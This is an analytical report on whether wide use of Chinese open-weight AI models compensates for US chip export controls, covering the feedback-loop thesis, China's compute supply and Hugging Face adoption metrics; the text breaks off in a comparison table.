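# Open-weight AI models under chip export controls: whether wide use helps developers reach the frontier

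## Open-weight models, chip export controls and the feedback claim

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many of the strongest come from Chinese companies, including Alibaba (maker of Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). Since October 2022, the United States has limited the advanced chips these companies can buy. Their models have nonetheless stayed near the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time. The frontier gap is the time another group of developers takes to match a frontier model's capability. The Hindustan Times, in *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, put that gap at about six months for Chinese developers in late 2026 and expected new chip rules to hurt them.

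One common explanation for the small gap is feedback. Free models spread widely, and their use produces data, software, research, talent and money that improve the next model, which spreads further. On this view, the ecosystem makes up for some of the missing hardware. The best-known version of the argument is *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

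### What a developer publishes and what it keeps

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a recipe for combining them. The computer takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), uses the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and predicts the next token. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them to compute each token.

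Training finds a model's weights by starting from random values, predicting the next token in a vast body of text, comparing each prediction with the real token and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. This first stage, called pre-training, occupies large numbers of chips for weeks or months and produces a base model. Further training, or fine-tuning, adjusts the finished weights on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as corrected answers or programming tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed. Anyone who has the weights can do this, and the resulting model is called a derivative. According to Luong, adapting an open base model to a particular job takes days rather than months.

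Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, does not change the model's weights. Use improves a model only if someone collects data from that use and includes it in later training, so a feedback loop requires a way for the data to get from users to the developer.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives away the finished product of training. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) explains that people can then run the model outside the developer's own app or programming interface, modify it and build products on it, while keeping their data to themselves. Licences set the legal limits, which loosened in 2025. Alibaba had restricted two sizes of Qwen 2.5 to research use, but released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model under the MIT licence. Both licences permit nearly any use, and neither requires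 users to return data or improvements. Some developers have since tightened their terms. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models together with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

The developer of an open-weight model usually keeps the training data and code private, and nobody can repeat the training from the start without them. When people use the model through the developer's own service (first-party use), the developer can record requests, answers and corrections. When they run downloaded weights on their own machines or through another company's hosting service (third-party use), those records stay with the user or the host. The developer of a very popular open-weight model can therefore see very little of its use.

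### What the chip export controls restrict

The first controls, of October 2022, covered the most powerful chips for training language models and the equipment for manufacturing semiconductors. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney explain in *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) that the chip restrictions apply to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies headquartered in those countries wherever they operate. The chips are restricted because armed forces can use them, although they also run chatbots. Under the earlier rules, a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in a third country. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, announced a rule against this practice in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to Morrison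 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The chip rules do not prevent a Chinese company from publishing a model, or an American company from downloading it.

### The "Two Loops" thesis

Luong describes a digital loop and a physical loop. In the digital loop, Chinese companies release capable models openly and at low prices, and developers around the world adopt them, adapt them and build on one another's improvements. In the physical loop, factories, logistics firms and robot makers deploy the models and use the operating data they collect to improve them. This loop runs on chips well below the leading edge. Luong concludes that US policy addresses the digital loop by restricting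 training chips but largely misses the physical one.

The paper lists three advantages of the digital loop. The first is that leading developers can refine one another's base models and so avoid the cost of pre-training. Luong's example is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of R1. DeepSeek reports that it can outperform o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. A table in the paper lists R1 itself as built on Qwen and Meta's Llama, but this is true only of R1's smaller distilled versions; DeepSeek built the full R1 on its own base model. The example therefore supports a narrower point than the one Luong draws from it. It shows a strong model improving a weaker one at low cost, but it doesn't explain how the strong model was developed, which is what matters for reaching the frontier.

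The second advantage is that firms can adapt the models to special uses. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fine-tuned a small Qwen model to write captions for videos, and the result was the most downloaded model on the hosting platform Hugging Face in late 2025. Small and medium-sized firms gain the most because they can start with a ready-made model and spend their money on adapting it.

The third advantage Luong describes is that a widely downloaded model makes an unknown company better known, which helps it attract engineers, investors and customers. Moonshot AI and the Shanghai company MiniMax are examples. MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their price doubled on the first day.

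In the first two cases, the immediate gain went to DeepSeek and ByteDance rather than to Alibaba, which had published the weights. Luong can count this as a success because the paper looks at the country rather than at individual companies, and describes a technical commons that raises the level of Chinese AI as a whole. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, has made the same case with the image of a study group in which everyone builds on everyone else's public releases. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes him, and also quotes a sceptic, Moonshot AI founder Yang Zhilin. In August 2025, after his company had published Kimi K2, Yang said that open release does not help to improve the base model, though it can bring in more customers who build on it. One founder's opinion does not settle the question, but Yang had little reason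 to understate the benefits of his own strategy.

Most of the figures in *Two Loops* measure adoption, including downloads and the more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen models. They support the claim that release leads to use. Luong supports the further claim, that use leads to a better model, with examples and a plausible mechanism but no measurement. Luong also concedes that leading closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service or an approved host, remained slightly ahead on most measures, and that success with open models had not yet clearly led to market share in applications.

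Luong calls it "an open question" whether China's open approach reflects a real preference or an adaptation to necessity. (Kotasthane and colleagues quote the paper as calling the strategy "a coherent doctrine", a firmer verdict than its body contains.) The answer affects how much can be inferred from the success of Chinese models. A shortage of chips might push companies to publish their models, because they cannot serve the world from their own data centres, and also to find more efficient ways to train. Openness and rapid progress would then appear together even if neither caused the other.

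Kotasthane and colleagues reject the chip shortage as the main motive for publishing model weights. Alibaba has the largest cloud business in China and publishes the most, while smaller companies with fewer chips often tried to charge for access first. Meta published Llama without facing any export controls. These are good reasons to doubt that scarcity alone explains why companies publish. Kotasthane and colleagues also assume that China has computing power to spare for inference. That is harder to reconcile with a Hindustan Times report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned his company's shortfall could worsen over the next two years.

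*Two Loops* carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Eight months later, the Commission returned to the subject in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), with a chapter on Chinese AI from chips to weights. According to *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), a UA.News article citing CNBC, the Commission judged that the gap in available computing power was still significant, primarily because of the export controls. Feedback may have helped Chinese developers cope with that gap without removing it.

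Other writers draw different conclusions from the same spread of models. The House Homeland Security Committee is mainly concerned that American firms will become dependent on Chinese models after downloading, adapting and renaming them, and later find them costly to replace. That could happen even if use contributed nothing to the next model. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times applies the feedback argument to hardware in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026). The analyst Ma Jihua told the paper that customers' experience with domestic chips helps improve the chips and their software, and that a larger market for inference could help pay for developing training chips.

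### How strong a loop has to be

Kotasthane and colleagues draw these loops as arrows between causes and effects, but don't say how strong the effects are. A loop can be real and still too weak to matter, so its strength has to be established. The arithmetic here uses invented numbers as an illustration and is not an estimate.

Suppose that a developer improves its model by an amount x through its own work. The better model attracts extra use, and the extra use produces by-products such as data, software or revenue. Some of these reach the developer, who turns them into further improvement. The feedback gain, g, is the share of the initial improvement that comes back after one round of use:

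g = share of by-products that reaches the developer × improvement that these bring × extra use that the improvement brings

The second factor is a rate per unit of by-product, and the third a rate per unit of improvement. After one round the developer has gained a further gx. That gain attracts use in its turn and brings back g²x, then g³x, and so on. With g below 1, the whole series comes to a finite total:

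x + gx + g²x + g³x + … = x / (1 − g)

| Feedback gain g | Total improvement | Rounds until nine tenths of the total has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.43x | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2x | 3 |
| 0.8 | 5x | 10 |
| 1 or more | no limit | never |

The loop sustains itself only if its gain is 1 or more. Below that, it amplifies work that the developer has to keep doing by other means, and it stops when that work stops. Luong writes of a "compounding force", which is true of any positive gain because each round builds on the last, but at a gain of 0.3 the effect has almost disappeared after two rounds. If one round of release, use and retraining takes half a year, a loop with a gain of 0.8 needs about five years to deliver nine tenths of its fivefold amplification.

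Because g is a product, a single small factor can make it small. Suppose g is 0.3 when half of the by-products reach the developer. If most users move to downloaded copies and that share falls to a tenth, g drops to 0.06 and the total to 1.06x, however many people use the model. Chips also enter the formula, because a developer needs them to turn new data into a better model and to serve the extra users that model attracts to the developer's own service. A shortage of computing power can therefore weaken the feedback loop that is supposed to make up for it. The formula also tends to overstate the total by holding g constant, since the thousandth correction of a similar mistake will normally teach a developer less than the first.

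### Absolute and relative gain

A developer can gain from feedback and still come no closer to the frontier, because what it publishes also helps its rivals. Let h be the improvement rivals draw from the same round of use, again as a share of x. Feedback then narrows the gap by only g − h in each round.

Suppose the developer's own work adds 10 points on a capability test, with g at 0.3 and h at 0.2. The first round of feedback adds 3 points for the developer and 2 for its rivals, so the distance between them shrinks by 1. Over all rounds, ignoring any feedback loops of the rivals' own, the developer gains 4.3 points and the rivals 2.9, which narrows the distance by 1.4 points. Feedback leaves the distance unchanged if h is 0.3 and widens it by 1.4 points if h is 0.4, although the developer still gains 4.3 points from feedback. Dividing the points by the pace at which the frontier moves converts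 them to a frontier gap.

Open-weight models have helped rivals in both China and the United States. Meinhardt and colleagues recount that many Chinese developers began by building on Meta's Llama, and Luong reports that Meta later turned towards closed models partly out of fear that Chinese companies were using Llama to catch up. More recently, Yeni Şafak reports in *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on a base model from China's Moonshot AI. Who counts as a rival depends on whether the comparison is between companies or countries. When DeepSeek builds on Alibaba's Qwen, Alibaba has helped a competitor, but Chinese developers as a group have lost nothing.

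Luong does address relative gain, though not in these terms. The argument is that Chinese models on international platforms benefit from data, comments and derivatives from around the world, while China's data security law restricts what flows out of the country. If that is right, g exceeds h. But American developers also have access to the derivatives and comments on such platforms, and the law protects a Chinese advantage only in data that Chinese companies hold and can use.

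### Six channels

By-products of use can reach a later model through six main channels, which differ in who is able to collect them.

| Channel | What wide use produces | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage data | Requests, answers, corrections and task outcomes | The developer in first-party use; the user or host in third-party use |
| Model outputs | Answers on which someone can train another model (distillation) | Anyone who can run or query the model |
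| Methods | Research and derivatives on a shared base model | Everyone, where the researchers publish |
| Software | Faster programs for running models, and support for Chinese chips | Everyone, where the code is open; otherwise its owner |
| Talent and money | Recruits, revenue and investment | Mainly the developer and its investors |
| Industrial data | Records from machines, production lines and robots | The company that runs the equipment, and those with whom it shares them |

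Usage data and money can give a developer an advantage over its rivals if people use the developer's own service. Methods and open software spread most easily to other developers, so they give the least advantage. The gains from different channels add up, so six weak channels with gains of 0.05 each would give a g of 0.3.

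## How much computing power the controls leave

Chinese developers can still get advanced chips, but the export controls have made them scarce. The size of the shortage is hard to establish because the US government has changed the rules almost every year and nobody publishes an official count of the AI chips in China.

### United States chip rules, 2022 to 2026

The first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain equipment for making semiconductors, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections between chips. The bureau's October 2023 update, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), stopped sales of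 those chips too.

In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs interprets the change as an attempt to close loopholes (*The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). On the same day, the bureau added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which lists parties that need a licence to receive controlled American goods (*Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*, 2024).

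A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a foundry to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau narrowed the ways to do so in November 2026. Without the rule, Huawei and other Chinese chip designers might have their chips made abroad.

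Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, for China. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that the H20 was still below the control threshold in February 2025. The Trump administration began requiring a licence for it that April and agreed in July to grant licences.

The next decision concerned the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the conditions included a cap on shipments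 to China and Macau at half the quantity sold to American customers, testing by an independent laboratory in the United States, and a 25% tariff on the way to China. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

Few H200s reached Chinese data centres, because Beijing restricted imports as well. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" so far, as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia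 chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, and about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong.

The Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. CNA's report implies that an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 in late 2025, before prices on the unofficial market tripled. At that price the stockpile would be worth more than $22 billion. Nvidia's sales of all licensed chips of the H200's generation to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, enough to buy about 64,000 H200s at the same price. Earlier shipments can't explain the difference if Kessler was right in July. Whatever the stockpile's size, probably tens of thousands of H200s are in use on the mainland.

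The computing power that the controls leave Chinese developers may not grow soon. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive told analysts on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping the AI chips Washington had approved for China. She gave no reason. A few days later, Trump said Washington wanted to sell China only less advanced chips, and Beijing repeated its objections to the controls in response, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*.

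The rule on rented chips took effect that week, and its threshold is low. A data centre's chips need a licence if it supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts the limit to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Linked data centres count as one. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to Chinese companies.

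According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau previously advised that the export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity. Data centres with existing Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Chinese models released by the end of 2026 therefore provide little evidence of how developers will manage under the new rule.

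### Where the chips come from

Researchers estimate China's supply of computing power from trade data, company reports and court documents. They usually express it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same processing speed. The research organisation Epoch AI covers illegal imports in *Diversion and resale* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has estimated domestic production and rented capacity. Feith's analysis, published by the Hudson Institute, cites the Institute for Progress's production figures, and Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* gives the think tank's forecast for rented chips.

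| Source of chips | Estimate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Bought before the rules, permitted since, or made in China | About 1.2 million H100-equivalents together, through 2025 | Arithmetic from Epoch AI |
| H200s permitted in 2026 | About 10,000 at each of several companies | CNA |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or roughly 150,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents | Institute for Progress, in Feith |
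| Rented abroad | Nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, as forecast without the new rule | Institute for Progress, in Hindustan Times |
| Illegal imports | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, median 660,000 | Epoch AI |

The B300 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the conversion assumes that it does the work of about two and a half H100s.

The 1.2 million in the first row is derived from Epoch AI's figures. Indictments and press investigations pointed to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI puts at about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. Adding the median estimate for smuggling gives a national stock of close to 1.9 million at the end of 2025, about a third of it smuggled. Across Epoch AI's range for smuggling, the total could be from 1.5 to 2.8 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*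 criticizes such work for involving far too much guessing and calls for the US government to require more information from cloud companies.

Nobody seems to have separately estimated how many of the chips bought before October 2022 remain. At that time, Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Its standard data-centre chip, the A100, is about a third as fast as an H100, so this stock matters less every year.

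Developers have probably trained some published models on banned chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical traces of Blackwell hardware in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models. Such traces could identify the type of chip but not its location, so a developer could have trained on smuggled chips in China or on chips it rented abroad under the bureau's older guidance.

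The RTX PRO 5500, a card for powerful desktop computers, is the newest chip that Nvidia may still sell. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of them, mainly for inference, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. One source told Reuters, whose report the paper carried, that buyers might receive only 5% to 10% of their orders, which would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards for these three companies. Such a large order of desktop cards for data-centre work is a sign of how short of computing power the companies are.

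China's domestic production is small compared with American supply. The Institute for Progress expects the United States to produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, so Huawei's output would be between 1% and 2% of that. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares Huawei with Nvidia alone and estimates that Huawei's output will be below 4% of Nvidia's in 2026. It estimates that without foreign memory, this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028, because Nvidia's production is growing much faster. These figures are compatible with news reports that Chinese chips now dominate the Chinese market. Huawei's share of that market rose largely because Nvidia's fell to almost nothing, and the market remains undersupplied.

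Shortages of lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory hold back China's output of AI chips, according to CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026). Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon. Chinese factories cannot buy the ones that print the finest patterns in a single step, so they repeat the step with older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Nearly all high-bandwidth memory comes from two South Korean companies and one American one. This memory goes beside each processor in an AI chip, so factories cannot finish the chips without it, even if they produce plenty of processors. While the controls cover both the machines and the memory, more money can raise output only slowly.

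Renting chips may have been the easiest way to expand computing power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the pool of rentable chips at about 9 million H100-equivalents, nearly five times the estimated stock in China. How much of this pool Chinese companies used is uncertain, but Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China". The Institute for Progress expected smuggled chips to supply only 7% of the total by the end of 2027. This is much less than Epoch AI's figure of a third, but the two figures are for different years, and the Institute's total also includes rented chips.

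### The size of the shortage

Capital spending gives a first measure of the gap in computing power. Large American technology companies spent at least $350 billion in 2025 and their Chinese counterparts less than $40 billion, a ratio of about nine to one. Both sums include spending on things other than AI chips. Chinese companies also get less computing power for their money when they buy on the unofficial market.

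The difference between the largest training runs was greater. Published estimates put the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and that of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10²⁵, about 33 times less. Researchers often make such estimates with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the weights that a model uses for each token. Of the six operations, two compute the prediction and about four compute how to adjust the weight. With Qwen3-Max's 36 trillion training tokens, the estimate implies about 70 billion active parameters. Alibaba has not published the real number, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were off by a good deal. But the ratio of 33 compares China's biggest developer with an American company that was unusually willing to spend on training, and it would be smaller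 for many other pairs.

Training runs differ more than national spending does partly because many Chinese companies share the available chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly complained to investors that the United States has perhaps three developers of general-purpose models while China has far too many, all doing the same work with thinly spread resources.

### Liang Wenfeng's figures

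That remark comes from a leaked document. Liang spoke to investors for about four hours during DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which raised 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in May 2026, and a purported transcript spread on the Chinese internet in July. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reported on minutes of the meeting for the financial news service Yicai. The Low Down (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, translated some of the questions and answers.

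Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the document when these accounts appeared, and Bloomberg had not verified it. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) does report that DeepSeek had suspended its next funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors. His reaction makes it likely that the document has a real basis, but any single number in it could still be wrong.

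According to the minutes, as Zhang describes them, DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips (the generation of the H100 and H200), most of which had arrived in the previous two months. The minutes also contain a claim that DeepSeek had achieved comparable results with about one-twentieth of the computing power. Zhang clearly presents this as a comparison with leading American AI companies, though some reports applied the fraction to China as a whole. The chip count fits Zhang's account, since twenty times 20,000 is 400,000, a plausible number for one large American developer but far too small for the whole United States. The fraction therefore doesn't measure China's national shortage.

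An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and a well-run training job uses about 40% of that capacity. On those assumptions, DeepSeek could complete a run the size of Qwen3-Max's in about three weeks with 20,000 chips. A run the size of Grok 4's would take roughly two years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

Liang also said that the largest American models have roughly 800 billion active parameters, against tens of billions in China's most advanced ones, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model that large even if it spent all its new funding on computing power. This seems too strong if he meant a single training run. Training such a model on 100 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or some 350 million hours of H100 time. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, that would cost about $1 billion, a seventh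 of the money raised. His claim is more plausible if he was including the cost of buying a cluster at the prices Chinese companies pay and of all the work that precedes a successful run.

The minutes rate Huawei's hardware more highly than most American analysts do. They describe its 950 SuperPod as comparable in performance and price with systems built on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, and name production capacity as the main constraint. Feith reports that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the new Ascend 950PR still trails the H100 of 2022. Both can be right, since a SuperPod is a large cluster and Feith compares single chips. Huawei can make up for weak chips by linking more of them, but each additional chip needs processors and memory that China struggles to make, so this approach uses up the limited supply faster.

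Liang also attributed every difference between DeepSeek and its American competitors, in talent, models and applications, to computing resources. He was asking investors for money to buy computing power, which gave him a reason to emphasise it. Elsewhere in the same meeting, as translated by The Low Down, he attributed part of the gap to American companies' earlier start on high-quality training data prepared by people. He said that more money or chips would not speed up DeepSeek's own work on such data.

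### Training runs, experiments and inference

Developers use chips for three kinds of work, and a shortage affects each differently. The final training run is the most demanding because thousands of chips work on a single problem for weeks and constantly exchange results, which requires fast processors and fast connections. A developer with too few of these chips can train a smaller model, use less data or wait longer.

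Before the final training run, researchers train many small models to find out which ideas work. Liang told investors that this exploratory research needs very few chips and mostly depends on ideas. That is probably true of the first test of an idea, but methods that help a small model sometimes fail in a large one, so researchers have to repeat promising tests on larger and larger models before the final run. A company with twenty times as many chips can try more ideas at those larger sizes and find its mistakes earlier. Having fewer chips also has some benefit. Liang argued that American developers are worse at keeping costs down because they have never needed to learn how.

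Inference is the easiest work to do on weaker chips because a developer can split it into separate requests and send them to separate machines. Beijing's import policy reflects this. According to CNA, officials were prepared to allow limited numbers of H200s for training and wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference.

It still takes a lot of chips. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. DeepSeek's R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so serving 1 trillion tokens a day would take:

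2 × 37 billion × 1 trillion = 7.4 × 10²² operations a day

This averages about 8.6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second over the day. About 860 H100s could handle that at full utilisation, but chips spend much of their time waiting for memory to deliver the model's weights, and demand rises and falls during the day. At 30% utilisation the service needs roughly 2,900 chips, and at 10% about 8,600.

The service would occupy between a seventh and two-fifths of DeepSeek's reported stock of 20,000 chips. At the lower utilisation, it would have needed nearly all the chips the company had before the latest deliveries. In about 200 days, it would use as many operations as Qwen3-Max's entire training is estimated to have taken. A model with 800 billion active parameters would need about 22 times as many chips for the same traffic, or 62,000 at 30% utilisation. An investor at Liang's meeting said that such a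 model can be trained but is very expensive to serve.

Publishing the weights lets other companies do this work on their own or rented chips. An American hosting company can run a Chinese open-weight model on Blackwell chips that the model's developer is not allowed to buy. The November 2026 rule should not affect this arrangement, since it applies to computing power supplied to or for companies with headquarters in China. It is much more restrictive for a Chinese developer that wants to serve foreign customers itself from rented chips. That developer can use up to 750 H100s in one data centre without triggering the licence requirement, which would handle only about 90 to 260 billion tokens a day in the example above.

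When users run a model through another company's service, how much this helps the developer with training depends on which chips it frees. DeepSeek's H-series chips can both serve users and train models, so every user who goes elsewhere leaves more capacity for experiments and training runs. A company that already serves its users from Huawei chips or RTX cards gains less, because those chips are the least suited to a large training run. People who would never have used the developer's own service don't free any chips. In exchange for the freed capacity, the developer gives up usage data and the fees that the hosting company collects.

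## Who uses open-weight models, and how use is counted

Nobody can observe all the use of open-weight models, so researchers count downloads of the weights, published derivatives, tokens that pass through a shared gateway, and survey answers. Chinese models now lead on the first three measures. China's share ranges from 17% to 92%, depending on what researchers count and what they divide it by.

### Downloads from Hugging Face

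The most common measure of use is downloads from the hosting platform Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Chinese models had taken the lead in late July 2025. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had 942 million downloads, about four-fifths of the Chinese total and nearly twice as many as Meta's Llama.

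Hugging Face counts a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, published in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls this "a very noisy metric." Automated software tests can download the same model repeatedly without ever prompting it, while a company may download a model once and use it to answer millions of requests. The figures also omit downloads from other platforms, such as ModelScope.

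Lambert and Brand changed how they counted downloads at about the time Chinese models pulled ahead. They removed suspicious spikes from the data up to July 2025 but added later downloads unfiltered. Some of the growth since then may be automated traffic that the earlier filter would have removed. The change affects models from every country, but it probably inflates the counts for small models most, because they take few computing resources to load in automated tests.

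Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads. Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters, had 108 million downloads by May 2026, more than four times as many as DeepSeek's R1, a model over a thousand times its size. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the tracked models of OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai together. Among models above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads. Most downloads are therefore of models far below the frontier, and Qwen's total is a poor measure of demand for the strongest open models.

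### Derivatives, from Mistral to Llama to Qwen

A derivative shows more commitment than a download because it takes work to make. Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by a Hugging Face tag that names the parent model. They exclude copies that only change the file format and derivatives with five or fewer downloads. That threshold is low enough that a burst of spam in June 2024 passed it. The count also misses derivatives that companies do not release.

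The French company Mistral led first. In December 2023, 57% of new derivatives were based on its models, mainly Mistral 7B and Mixtral. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and the more popular Llama 3.1 in July, and its share peaked at 44% in August. Qwen began its rise with Qwen 2.5 that September. Its share grew from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell to 11%. The share for all Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, so nearly all new derivatives of Chinese models that month were based on Qwen.

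Downloads shifted more slowly than derivatives. Qwen passed Llama in downloads only in September 2025, with 325.4 million to Llama's 323.7 million, and Llama gained another 150 million in the next six months although Meta had largely stopped updating it. Old models remain in tutorials, products and test programs long after better ones appear. Derivative counts change faster because people choose a parent model for each new project. These counts show that a leading model family can lose its place within about a year.

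Model quality seems to have driven these changes. Chinese open models overtook American ones on public rankings in December 2024, seven months before they did so in downloads. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because users tend to pick the best open model available. If so, improvement attracts a lot of extra use, which is one of the three factors in the feedback gain. Qwen's wide choice of sizes and permissive licences probably also helped, and the counts can't separate these causes.

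### The Relative Adoption Metric

Because small models collect so many more downloads, Lambert and Brand also compare each model with others of similar size and age. Their Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) is a ratio:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads model m has t days after its release. C₁₀ is the number the tenth-ranked model in m's size class, b, had at the same age. A score above 1 means that m has more downloads than the tenth-ranked model had at that age. Lambert and Brand chose tenth place rather than the average because a few extremely popular models would distort the average.

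GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had 10.3 million downloads after 90 days and scored 21.7. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 at the same age and scored 0.59. GPT-OSS had 16 times the downloads but 37 times the score because each model's downloads are divided by a benchmark for its size class. At 90 days, that benchmark works out at about 475,000 downloads for models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, including GPT-OSS, and about 1.1 million for larger models, including V3.2. DeepSeek made five of the ten most downloaded models in the larger class. V3.2 would have scored about 1.4 against the smaller class's benchmark.

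GPT-OSS was still clearly the more popular download. It is less than a fifth of the size of V3.2, so many more people have the hardware to run it. But V3.2's low score covers only its first 90 days, and by 23 May 2026 it had 16 million downloads, the fourth-highest total in its class. People also used V3.2 without downloading it. In late February it was the fifth most used model on OpenRouter, a gateway to hosted models, according to ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка*.

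### Why another study gives China 17%

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal download records. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, it attributes 17.1% of downloads to Chinese developers and 15.8% to American ones. *The ATOM Report*'s totals imply a much larger Chinese share, 56%.

| | *The ATOM Report* | *Economies of Open Intelligence* |
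|---|---|---|
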